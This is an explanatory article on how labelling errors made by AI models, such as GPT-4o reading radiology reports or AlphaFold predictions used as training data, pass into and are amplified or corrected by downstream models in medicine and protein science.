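# How errors spread when AI models label training data in medicine and science

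## What machine-made labels are and how they are used

A label is the recorded answer that goes with an example in a data set. The label for a chest X-ray might be the word "pneumonia". For a CT scan it might be an outline around a tumour, and for a protein sequence it might be a note of what the protein does in the cell. Most medical AI learns from such pairs by *supervised training*. A training program gives the model an example, compares the model's output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the output closer to the label, without checking whether the label is correct. It repeats this thousands or millions of times.

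Programs now produce many of these answers in medicine and parts of science. A *machine-made label* comes from a model or a set of hand-written rules, rather than from a person or a measurement. The program that assigns it is the *labeller*, and a model trained or tested on such labels is a *downstream model*. An *expert label* comes from a qualified person, and medical papers often call it a gold-standard label. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, which used GPT-4 to answer yes or no for 52 diagnoses in MRI reports, calls machine-made labels "silver standard".

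Machine-made labels save a great deal of labour, but they can pass one model's mistakes on to the next. These mistakes sometimes grow and sometimes shrink.

### Why experts cannot label everything

A model needs many labelled examples because the same disease looks different across patients, scanners and body positions, and because rare conditions turn up only in large collections. If one scan in 1,000 shows a condition, 10,000 scans hold about ten examples of it. Medical images are plentiful. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* cites a World Health Organization estimate of 3.6 billion imaging procedures a year. But Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical image data sets in *Project Imaging-X* and found that most held only thousands of images, compared with billions in the largest general-purpose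 collections. They attribute the small sizes to the need for clinical experts, privacy rules and the cost of equipment.

The time an expert needs depends on the kind of label. In *Merlin Plus*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist outline the tumours on 20 CT scans twice, once from scratch and once by correcting a model's draft. Scans with tumours larger than two centimetres took 52 minutes by hand and 18 with the draft. Even with drafts, four radiologists needed five months to finish 1,153 outlines. These outlines are extra work because nobody draws them in routine hospital work (*Report Supervision*, 2026), whereas radiologists already write a report for every scan.

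Turning reports into labels by hand is much quicker, but still slow for large collections. *Development of image-based decision support systems* used 18,000 chest X-ray reports that two research assistants had labelled by hand, at an average of 39.4 seconds each, or about 197 hours in total. At that pace, one person would need nearly 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to label the 227,835 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one American hospital. The makers of the big chest X-ray collections used programs instead. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts these with expert-labelled collections, which often contain fewer than 1,000 images.

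Expert labels can be wrong too. When two radiologists in the *Merlin Plus* project outlined the same tumours, their outlines had an average overlap score of 53% (twice the shared volume, divided by the sum of the two volumes). These tumours were hard to outline; an earlier study had reported 86% for pancreatic tumours. An expert label is better thought of as a *reference standard*, the answer that testers have agreed to treat as correct.

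### One chain, from report to hospital

In a typical chain, a radiologist writes a report, a language model turns the report into yes-or-no findings, an image classifier learns from those findings, and a hospital uses the classifier. Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026), in *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, built every stage except hospital use, with 2,097 chest X-ray examinations from MIMIC-CXR.

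A radiologist writes a report to answer the question of the doctor who ordered the scan, not to list everything visible, so labels taken from the report can miss findings. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 chest X-rays to one group of radiologists and the matching reports to another. The group reading the images found 121 enlarged hearts, and the group reading the reports identified 11% of them. Most of the disagreements in the study came from findings that the reporting radiologist had no reason to act on, such as signs of old age or a condition that had not changed since the last scan.

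*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) found much the same in 500 examinations. Radiologists saw 151 enlarged hearts on the images, but 101 of them counted as absent according to the reports. This was partly because the report reader saw only the summary paragraph, and partly because intensive-care radiologists, who look at repeated films of the same patient, often do not mention a large heart unless it changes. The usual convention then turns "not mentioned" into "no". Conversely, in 65 cases the report mentioned fluid around the lung that the image readers did not see, partly because the reporting radiologist knew the earlier films and wrote of fluid that had "decreased". At least one report wrongly left out fluid that was there.

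Reports also vary with personal habit. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, distinguish exhaustive reports, which list every normal and abnormal finding, from minimal ones, which list only the important abnormalities. They used a language model to condense the normal findings in a set of reference reports without changing the clinical meaning. This alone changed which report-writing model ranked first on one common score.

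Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o written instructions for labelling each report "diseased" or "no disease". They chose to count the hedged terms "possible", "likely" and "cannot exclude" as diseased. They then compared its labels with one radiologist's on 210 reports. GPT-4o agreed on 114 of the 126 reports that the radiologist called diseased and on 81 of the 84 others, or 92.9% overall. This compares well with older programs, for which researchers have reported mislabelling rates of up to 10%. But the radiologist also worked from the written reports, so the comparison measures only how well GPT-4o reads them. It would not reveal an enlarged heart that the report's writer left out.

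Losses from the two stages compound. In the 1,000 examinations that Olatunji and colleagues studied, people reading the reports identified 67% of the examinations that looked abnormal on the image, and a labelling program flagged 86% of the examinations those people had called abnormal. Ignoring any abnormal images the program labelled correctly by chance, its labels would catch about 58% of them.

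The classifier learns only from the images and the labels, so it can learn the labeller's habits along with the disease. Zhang and colleagues trained four image networks on roughly 1,470 examinations and tested them on about 420 others. Their test was unlikely to reveal this problem, because GPT-4o had labelled both sets. A study of endoscopy complications, *How machine learning on real world clinical data improves adverse event recording*, used a more careful test. For bleeding and perforation, the team labelled 500 of 2,490 cases by hand and tested only on those.

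Machine-made labels may also be used to test a classifier in a hospital, where it has to handle new patients and new machines. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* ran a classifier on every chest and rib X-ray from an emergency department between April and July 2023 without showing anyone the results, which is a sensible way to test a system safely. It scored the classifier against labels that a keyword program had pulled from the official reports. If the classifier found a fracture that the radiologist had missed, that finding would count as a false alarm.

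### The same error rates in different patients

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a labeller or classifier catches, and *specificity* is the share of people without the condition that it correctly labels as healthy. *Prevalence* is the share of patients who truly have the condition. In the check on 210 reports, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 96%. Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of exactly 90% and a specificity of exactly 96% labels 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill.

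| | Truly ill | Truly healthy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled "diseased" | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Labelled "no disease" | 5 | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 83 patients labeled "diseased", 38 (46%) are healthy. In the check, where 60% of the reports described disease, only 3 of 117 such labels were wrong. Overall accuracy has still risen from 92.9% to 95.7%, because more of the patients are now healthy and the labels are more often correct for healthy patients. Estimating prevalence by counting "diseased" labels would give 8.3% instead of 5%.

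A weaker model does much worse. The best of the four image networks, judged by how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones overall, had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 69%. Among the same 1,000 patients, it would flag about 335, about 296 of whom would be healthy. Both calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across groups of patients, but they often vary.

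### Four uses, and how common they are

In imaging, machine-made labels are used mainly to train models, as in the chain above, but also to test them, with the labels treated as the correct answers. Database curators use programs to fill in entries that nobody has examined, such as the likely function of a newly sequenced protein. Developers also use one model's judgements to steer the training of another, a method known as AI feedback.

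Nobody seems to have counted how many medical models depend on such labels for training. The overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* treats extracting labels from reports as a foundation for training diagnostic models, and adds that the labels in one of the best-known early collections proved much less accurate than its makers first reported. There are better counts for language models used as judges, which grade another system's answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 healthcare studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 that used such judges.

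A second review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), included 49 studies. The number rose quickly, from one in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 36 in 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. Thirty-seven of the studies used the AI judge only to grade, and three used its scores to train another model. Thirteen involved no human expert in checking the judge.

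### Data cascades and the meanings of "compounding"

Researchers worried about errors spreading this way before language models were used as labellers. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes purposes in India, the United States and East and West Africa, 19 of them in health. They coined the term *data cascades* for "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which leave a project needing more and more repairs. They found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one example, developers trained eye-disease detection models on spotless images, and the models failed in use when small specks of dust got onto the images.

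The interviewees came through professional networks and personal contacts, so 92% is not a rate for the whole field. The cascades mostly began with equipment that drifted, developers who lacked medical or local knowledge, and poor records, rather than with machine-made labels. But the explanation for why people noticed so late also applies to machine-made labels. Teams had no measure of data quality and watched the finished system's accuracy instead, and some cascades took two or three years to surface. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a newer interview study, extends the concern to synthetic data, judgements made by models, and pseudolabels, which are labels that a model assigns to unlabelled data.

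The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues argues that the errors of AI judges compound through chains of judges, amplify differences between groups of patients and spread unchecked. "Compounding" is a loose word for these three effects, which should be kept separate because each needs its own kind of experiment. The review has little data on any of them, and only one of its 49 studies tested for demographic bias.

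*Inheritance* means that the downstream model repeats an error that the labeller made. *Label noise* is any difference between the recorded labels and the true ones. Random noise tends to average out in a large training set, so not every error is inherited, but *systematic error*, which depends on the kind of case, does not average out. For example, if a labeller marks heart enlargement as absent in nearly every intensive care patient who has it, the classifier is consistently trained to call such hearts normal. To show inheritance, researchers have to check whether the two models fail on the same individual cases.

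*Amplification* means that the downstream model's error or bias is larger than a baseline, which can be either the labeller's own error or the error the same model would make after training on expert labels. The two baselines can give very different results. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels were 92.9% accurate and the four image networks averaged between 75% and 78%, so the error at least tripled when measured against the labeller. But GPT-4o worked from the radiologist's words, while the networks had the harder job of working from the image alone, with fewer than 1,500 examples to learn from. The two accuracy figures also use different reference standards. The study did not train the same networks on expert labels for comparison, so how much of the gap comes from bad labels is unknown.

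*Accumulation* means that errors from successive rounds of labelling or training add up. It requires a loop in which one model's output is used to train the next. For example, if the hospital's classifier starts drafting reports and a later team extracts labels from them to train a new classifier, the new classifier learns from labels that contain the first one's misses and adds errors of its own. The best-known example is model collapse, in which models trained again and again on model output lose rare cases and variety. To demonstrate accumulation, researchers have to run several rounds and measure the error after each one, because a single pass from report to classifier can't show errors adding up across rounds, however bad the labels are.

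## How a wrong label changes the model trained on it

A classifier for a yes-or-no question usually outputs a probability, such as 0.7 for a chest X-ray it rates as 70% likely to show pneumonia. The label is 1 for "diseased" and 0 for "no disease". With cross-entropy, the usual scoring rule, each training step pushes the output towards the label in proportion to the gap between them. If the output is 0.7, a correct label of 1 pushes it up with a strength of 0.3, while a wrong label of 0 pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. A wrong label therefore pushes harder than a correct one when the model's output is already roughly right.

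One label's push on the model's output hardly matters among thousands. Suppose 100 X-rays look alike to the model, and 80 are labelled 1 ("diseased") and 20 are labelled 0. If the model's output for these X-rays is q, the 1s push it up with a total strength of 80(1 − q) and the 0s push it down with a total strength of 20q. The two balance at q = 0.8, the share of X-rays labelled "diseased". So the model learns to estimate how often the labeller would write "diseased" for a case like this, which may differ from how often such patients are ill.

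### Three kinds of label error

Researchers classify label errors by what the chance of an error depends on. *Random* errors, also called symmetric noise, are equally likely for every label, as with typing mistakes. The chance of a *class-dependent* error depends only on the true answer. For example, a labeller might miss 10% of sick patients and wrongly flag 4% of healthy ones, regardless of their other characteristics. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied how to train on labels like these. The chance of a *case-dependent* error depends on the content of the case, as when a labeller overlooks enlarged hearts mainly in intensive care patients.

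*Imperfect Segmentation Labels* (2018), a study of liver outlines, suggests treating a human expert's labelling error as biased if the expert would repeat it when labelling the same image again. This test does not help with a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because the program would repeat every error. For such a program, it matters instead whether the same error occurs on other cases that the downstream model treats as similar.

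### The formula for a noisy yes-or-no label

Take a group of similar cases in which a share p is truly ill. The labeller has a false-positive rate a (the share of healthy patients it marks "diseased") and a false-negative rate b (the share of ill patients it marks "no disease"). It marks (1 − b)p of the group correctly as diseased and a(1 − p) wrongly. The total share of "diseased" labels is

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

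The model learns this probability instead of p. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the same formula for the general case, where a and b can differ between patients.

A labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96% labels 4% of healthy patients as diseased and 10% of diseased patients as healthy. If a patient's true probability of disease is p, the model trained on these labels learns to output 0.04 + 0.86p, so a true probability of 50% becomes 47%. A classifier that calls a patient diseased when its output exceeds 50% will therefore do so only when the true probability is above 53.5%, which is a small shift.

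One-sided errors can shift the threshold much further. The report readers in the study by Olatunji and colleagues caught only 11% of the enlarged hearts. If they were equally likely to miss an enlarged heart in any patient, and never reported one that wasn't there, a classifier trained on their labels would learn to output 11% of the true probability. Its output would never exceed 11%, so with a threshold of 50% it would never report an enlarged heart. Lowering the threshold to 5.5% would fix this.

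The fix works because the learned probability still rises with the true one whenever a + b is below 1, so the model can still rank patients correctly by how likely they are to be ill. At exactly 1, p drops out of the formula and the labels carry no information. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a study from gamma-ray astronomy, notes that the only difficulty with class-dependent errors is finding the right threshold. Researchers often measure ranking by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) reports that training for the best AUC has the same optimum with class-dependent errors as with clean labels. Anyone who knows a and b can also solve the formula for p, which is the idea behind some noise-correcting training methods.

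### What random errors cost

If false positives and false negatives both occur at rate r, a case with probability p of being positive is labelled positive with probability r + (1 − 2r)p. Subtracting one half gives (1 − 2r)(p − ½). When r is below 50%, this has the same sign as p − ½, so every case stays on the same side of the 50% threshold and the best possible classifier does not change. A model trained on such labels can be more accurate than its labeller.

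Random errors increase the number of examples a model needs. They shrink each case's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2r, which makes that distance harder to detect. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the model needs four times as many to detect half the distance. In general, it needs 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many, which is about 1.6 times at r = 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this scaling in *Label Noise*.

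Random label errors leave only the 50% threshold unchanged. Doctors often act at much lower probabilities, because missing a disease can be worse than a false alarm. Menon and colleagues show that any other threshold t moves to t + r(1 − 2t), where r is the fraction of labels flipped at random. If 20% of labels are flipped, a hospital that wants to flag patients above a 10% risk would have to set the threshold at 26%. At 10%, it would flag everyone, because the learned probability never falls below 20%.

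With more than two classes, models can tolerate more noise if the wrong labels are spread evenly. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that with ten classes, the best classifier for the correct labels is also the best for the noisy labels until 90% of them are wrong. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, the limit falls to 50%.

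Not every method reaches the best classifier, however. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two classes containing 90% and 10% of the cases, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Two common methods approached the lowest possible error, 7%, as the amount of data grew. A third, linear discriminant analysis, did not, because it relies on the average position of each class, and after the flips about 79% of the examples labelled as the rare class belonged to the common one. Large neural networks can fail in a different way, by memorising individual wrong labels instead of settling at the average of the labels.

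### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) measured how well models tolerate wrong training labels, using 10,604 scanned tissue slides. They changed between 1% and 50% of the training labels at random, trained three kinds of network ten times each, and tested them on manual labels. The tasks were to detect coeliac disease, assign lung samples to one of four classes, and mark up to five findings in colon samples. The table gives F1 scores for one of the networks, a vision transformer. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

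| Wrong training labels | Coeliac disease | Lung | Colon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0.914 | 0.763 | 0.831 |
| 10% | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| 20% | 0.879 | 0.759 | 0.829 |
| 50% | 0.480 | 0.643 | 0.807 |

All three networks got significantly worse on the coeliac task when 20% of the training labels were wrong, but on the other two tasks only at 50%. Marini and colleagues put the tolerance at 10% for the coeliac task, which is a yes-or-no task, and 20% for the others. They tested nothing between 10% and 20% or between 20% and 50%, so the true limits could be higher. The coeliac task also had only 1,499 training slides, compared with 2,550 for lung and 6,555 for colon. By the formula above, 1,499 slides with 20% random errors are equivalent to about 540 clean ones. As Marini and colleagues acknowledge, the smaller data set may explain the lower tolerance just as well as the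 type of task does.

Marini and colleagues also used a real labeller, a program that assigns labels from pathology reports and gets 2% to 5% of the labels wrong. Training on its labels gave results that did not differ significantly from training on manual labels. The program's errors clustered in long, wordy reports, and the researchers conclude that the percentage of errors matters more than the kind of error. There were too few errors to support that conclusion. Wordy reports also may not correspond to unusual-looking tissue. If they don't, the errors would be effectively random for a network given only the slide.

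*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) compared random label errors with simulated versions of the systematic errors human readers make. The study used 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half with pneumonia, and changed 5% to 25% of the labels. The random errors went in both directions, while the simulated systematic errors changed only healthy labels to pneumonia (false positives) or only pneumonia labels to healthy (false negatives). Each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered the AUC by 0.0043 with random errors, 0.0050 with false positives and 0.0045 with false negatives, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.74).

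This does not show that systematic errors are harmless. The study's systematic errors depended on the class but not on what the X-ray looked like, because the cases to mislabel were chosen at random. Such errors mainly shift the threshold, which does not affect the AUC. The AUC fell in all three conditions, probably because the training set was small and the network memorised wrong labels. According to the study, a bias shared by all readers, for example about ambiguous areas around a lesion, would be nearly impossible to correct.

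An older experiment appeared to show much greater sensitivity to wrong labels. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used 15,783 chest X-rays from two Korean hospitals, each with a diagnosis that a radiologist had confirmed with a CT scan. They drew samples of the same size from two public collections, NIH and CheXpert, whose labels came from programs that read reports. They flipped up to 32% of the training labels and trained a network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays. On the CT-confirmed images, the AUC fell by 0.097 when 2% of the labels were wrong. On the public images, it did not fall significantly until the rate went above 16%.

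Part of the difference may come from the test labels. Jang and colleagues left the labels of the public test images unchanged. A radiologist who checked 200 images from each collection agreed with only 65% to 68% of the NIH labels and 77% to 81% of the CheXpert labels. Wrong test labels pull the measured AUC towards 0.5, the value for guessing. If a share c of the images labelled abnormal are really normal, and a share d of those labelled normal are really abnormal, the measured change in AUC is the true change multiplied by 1 − c − d, assuming that the test errors are unrelated to the model's output. With a third of the labels wrong in each group, a true fall of 0.10 would be measured as about 0.03. In the NIH data, the measured changes at noise levels up to 16% ranged from a gain of 0.04 to a loss of 0.03, so a fall that small would be hard to detect.

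The effect of adding label errors also depends on how many training labels are already wrong. If a third are wrong, flipping a random 2% of all the labels raises the error rate only from 33.3% to 34%.

The steep fall on the CT-confirmed images is doubtful. In theory, random errors in 2% of the labels should harm performance about as much as losing 8% of the data, and Marini and colleagues found no significant loss in overall scores at that error rate. Jang and colleagues seem to have trained only one network at each noise level, and they say repeated training is needed. Their p-values are also odd. In CheXpert, a fall of 0.048 was not significant (p = 0.86), but a fall of 0.028 was highly significant.

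### When errors depend on the case

None of these label-flipping experiments tested the most dangerous kind of error, which depends on how the case looks. Suppose 1,000 patients have enlarged hearts, 800 on ordinary wards and 200 in intensive care, and two labellers each miss 200 of them. Labeller A misses 20% of each group (160 on the wards and 40 in intensive care), while labeller B misses 20 on the wards and 180 in intensive care. Suppose also that both label healthy hearts correctly, and that the classifier has plenty of data, uses a threshold of 50%, and can recognise intensive care X-rays by the tubes and wires.

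| | Patients | Missed: labeller A | Missed: classifier trained on A | Missed: labeller B | Missed: classifier trained on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wards | 800 | 160 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Intensive care | 200 | 40 | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The classifier follows the majority of the labels in each group. With labeller A, 80% of the labels in each group are right, so the classifier doesn't reproduce the errors. With labeller B, 90% of the labels in intensive care are wrong, so the classifier learns to classify enlarged hearts as normal when tubes and wires are present. More data of the same kind would only increase its confidence. If labeller B had missed just 110 of the 200 enlarged hearts in intensive care, the classifier would still have missed all 200, amplifying the labeller's errors.

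Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier stays the same when the error rate varies between cases, if the chance of an error is below 50% for every case and the same for ill and healthy patients. The permanent damage comes from cases where the labeller's most likely answer is wrong. Zhu and colleagues show that if these make up a share ε of all cases, no training method that uses only the noisy yes-or-no labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, however much data it has. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) likewise derives a minimum error that grows in proportion to the noise.

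This also explains why a high overall error rate can do little harm. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on everyday photographs, 40% of which people had labeled incorrectly. It still classified 95.7% of the test photographs correctly. They estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4% of the photographs.

Oyen and colleagues compared the kinds of error on artificial data with up to ten classes. A small neural network tolerated random and class-dependent errors up to roughly the predicted limits. Its accuracy dropped markedly at only 10% to 20% label noise when the wrong labels were given to the clearest cases, which lie far from the boundary between classes. Mistakes on borderline cases did less harm. A labeller that makes mistakes on blurry images may therefore be safer than one that consistently mislabels a clear-cut type of case.

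The same contrast appears in tumour outlines. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, distorted the outlines on brain MRI images and trained four networks on them. Large random distortions lowered the overlap with the correct outlines by only 4% to 6%, whereas shifting every outline by five pixels lowered it by about 10%. But this comparison understates the harm from random errors, because the program drew a new distortion each time an image was used in training, so the errors could average out even for a single image. A real labeller usually supplies one fixed outline. When Vorontsov and Kadoury instead paired some images with the wrong outlines and kept those pairings throughout training, the network did worse than it would have without those images.

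### How many errors are copies

In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) tested whether a smaller model inherits errors from the large language models that label its training data. They studied *named-entity recognition*, the task of marking names in text, such as those of people, diseases or chemicals. The large models labelled the training texts, and the smaller model learned from those labels. The researchers then ran both on expert-labelled test texts and counted how many of the smaller model's errors occurred where the large model had also erred.

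| Error by the smaller model | Share falling where the labeller also erred |
| --- | --- |
| Name marked with partly wrong boundaries | 81.1% |
| Name missed | 78.9% |
| Name invented | 63.4% |
| Name given the wrong type | 55.1% |

Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that the smaller model largely inherits missed names and wrong boundaries, and that it often makes the other two kinds of error independently. But some overlap would occur by chance. If the errors were unrelated, the labeller would be wrong about the names the smaller model missed as often as it is wrong about names in general. A rough calculation from the study's scores and error types puts the labeller's general error rate between 16% and 46%, depending on the texts and the instructions it was given. The 79% overlap for missed names is well above this range, while the 55% overlap for wrong types is not far above its upper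 end.

Chance overlap should be very low for invented names, because the labeller invents names in only a small part of the text that contains none. The 63% for invented names may therefore be stronger evidence of a link than the 79% for missed names.

Even when two models share far more errors than expected by chance, this does not prove that one learned them from the other, because some cases are hard for every model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of language models on questions that both had answered wrongly. In one of its data sets, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found positively correlated errors in at least 89% of 498 comparisons between pairs of models.

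If the same small model trained on expert labels made errors that overlapped with the large model's almost as often, most of the overlap would come from hard cases. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained such a model but report only its F1 scores (out of 100), not how often its errors overlapped with the large model's. On biomedical texts about chemicals and diseases, the large model scored 74.2, the small model trained on its labels 71.2, and the small model trained on expert labels 85.4. Expert labels thus removed about half of the small model's shortfall from a perfect score. Across the four data sets, they removed between a third and two-thirds. The large model's labels therefore clearly caused many of the small model's errors, but a good part of the overlap probably comes from names that the small model would have got wrong even with expert labels.

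## When training on a model's own labels improves it

The clearest case of a model becoming more accurate than its labeller comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. By 2021 researchers had determined the shapes of about 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known amino acid sequences. These experimental structures, held in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank, serve the same purpose as expert labels in medicine, but they come from measurement rather than opinion.

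### How AlphaFold 2 trained on its own predictions

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, predicts the position of a protein's atoms from its sequence. Its main evidence is an *alignment*, a stack of related sequences from other organisms, in which positions that change together are often close together in the folded protein. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a training procedure with four steps:

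1. They trained a first network on experimental structures.
2. They used it to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences, giving it the full alignment for each.
3. They kept the predictions in which the network had high confidence.
4. They trained a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the predictions and 25% from the experimental structures.

The filter in step 3 applied to parts of proteins as well as whole ones. According to the blogger seongokryu's *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, which compares how six structure predictors were trained, DeepMind scored each amino acid by how far its predicted distances to its neighbours differed from a generic pattern. Amino acids with low scores did not count in training. DeepMind had also chosen only sequences with at least 200 relatives in the alignment, so the network was likely to predict their structures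 well.

Jumper and colleagues report that the second round "considerably improves" accuracy. They measured the gain in an *ablation*, a comparison of versions with and without one component, on 87 protein segments and 2,261 whole chains. The main text charts the result but gives no number. They also say that the network reaches high accuracy when trained only on experimental structures, so self-training improved a system that already worked.

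Later networks seem to depend more heavily on predicted structures. SeedFold (2025) was trained on 26.5 million of them and 180,000 experimental ones. When its developers removed the predictions partway through training, accuracy within single proteins fell at once, seongokryu reports. The developers say this is because AlphaFold 2 had rules of geometry built into its design, whereas newer networks have to learn them from examples. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used about 9 million predicted structures and 160,000 experimental ones to train a network without most of AlphaFold's specialised parts. The network performed nearly as well as the best existing systems.

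### Where the extra accuracy comes from

If the new network could reproduce the first one's output, its output would already match the labels and training would change nothing. Jumper and colleagues prevented this by making the second network's task harder. The first network had predicted each structure from the full alignment, but the second had to predict the same structure after receiving only a sample of the alignment and a cropped piece of the protein. The labels therefore contained information missing from its input, much as GPT-4o's labels for chest X-rays contained information from reports that the image networks did not receive.

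The filter helps only if labels with higher confidence tend to be more accurate. AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called *pLDDT*, that predicts how well the distances around it will match an experiment. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than any structure in the training set. A score of 90 corresponded on average to a measured accuracy of 88.6, so the scores were *calibrated*, meaning right on average. They were less reliable for single proteins. Their correlation with measured accuracy was 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

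A strict threshold can make up for this if there are enough predictions to discard most of them. *NeoaPred* applies the same procedure to protein fragments bound to human immune molecules. It predicted 48,930 of these complexes, and removing those with a pLDDT below 92 left 7,860 (16%).

### What AlphaFold 3 learned from an older model

Parts of many proteins are *disordered*, meaning they keep moving and have no fixed shape. Experiments often cannot locate these parts, so the structure files leave them blank, and a network trained on the files gets no correction there. This became a problem with AlphaFold 3, which starts from random atom positions and refines them into a structure. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) found in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that such a network may produce compact, plausible-looking structure in regions that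 have none.

To reduce the false structure that AlphaFold 3 produced in disordered regions, its developers added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer usually predicts disordered regions as long, extended loops. After training on these predictions, AlphaFold 3 produced similar loops and much less false structure.

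AlphaFold 3 learned to produce these loops because the older model produced them systematically. The inherited pattern is useful because biologists can read a loop as a sign that the region is disordered. They would be wrong to take the loop's path through space literally, though, because a disordered region has no single shape to measure.

The transfer was incomplete. AlphaFold 3 still occasionally draws a neat helix in a disordered region, according to *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a guide from the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI. When the familiar loop is missing, the main warning is a confidence score (pLDDT) well below 50, so these scores need to be right. According to seongokryu, DeepMind trained them only on experimental structures. Seongokryu argues that training them on predicted structures would have passed on the older model's errors in estimating its own accuracy.

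### When a small bias does great harm

Other developers also train on DeepMind's predictions, which are available in the AlphaFold database. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects networks for *inverse folding*, which propose an amino acid sequence for a given structure. They paired experimental structures with AlphaFold's predictions for the same proteins. Corresponding atoms in each pair differed in position by about 0.2 ångströms on average, a seventh of the width of a carbon atom.

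Four inverse-folding networks were each trained once on experimental structures and once on predicted ones, then tested on experimental structures that neither training set contained. The networks recovered between 34% and 44% of the natural amino acids after training on experimental structures, but only 17% to 28% after training on predictions. (Guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids would recover 5%.) PiFold did best of the four after training on experimental structures (43.8%) and worst after training on predictions (17.2%).

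Tan and colleagues trace the loss to geometry that is too regular. Bond angles and lengths cluster more tightly around their typical values in the predicted structures than in the experimental ones. Better networks pick up more of these fine regularities, including ones that real proteins lack. AlphaFold also computed each structure from the sequence that the new network is trained to predict, so the predicted geometry may contain information about the sequence that an experimental structure doesn't.

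In this experiment the predicted structure was the input and the natural sequence was the label, so the labels were correct. The networks failed because the test structures differed slightly from the training structures. The effect still counts as amplification when measured against the same network trained on experimental data, since PiFold's share of wrong amino acids rose from 56% to 83%. Tan and colleagues used only predictions in the second training set, so the result does not show how much harm remains when the set also includes experimental structures.

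The same predictions worked well for SimpleFold, because a network that predicts whole structures can be off by 0.2 ångströms and still be very accurate. AlphaFold 2's median error in CASP14, a blind prediction contest held in 2020, was 0.96 ångströms. An inverse-folding network, however, depends on the fine detail where the bias lies. It is therefore hard to judge from an average error rate whether a set of machine-made labels is good enough without knowing what the downstream model will use them for.

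Tan and colleagues also developed a partial fix. They displaced atoms in experimental structures, trained a network to put them back, and then ran AlphaFold's predictions through it. Inverse-folding networks trained on the adjusted predictions did significantly better on several test sets.

Other developers have replaced the data. NVIDIA's *proteina atomistica data* describes sequences in the AlphaFold database whose structures other leading predictors could not reproduce. NVIDIA used one program to design new sequences for the database's structures and another to predict the structures of those sequences, so that the sequences and structures would agree. However, Boltz-1, one of the predictors the description names, was trained on about 270,000 AlphaFold 2 predictions. The two may therefore share errors, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence that a structure is correct.

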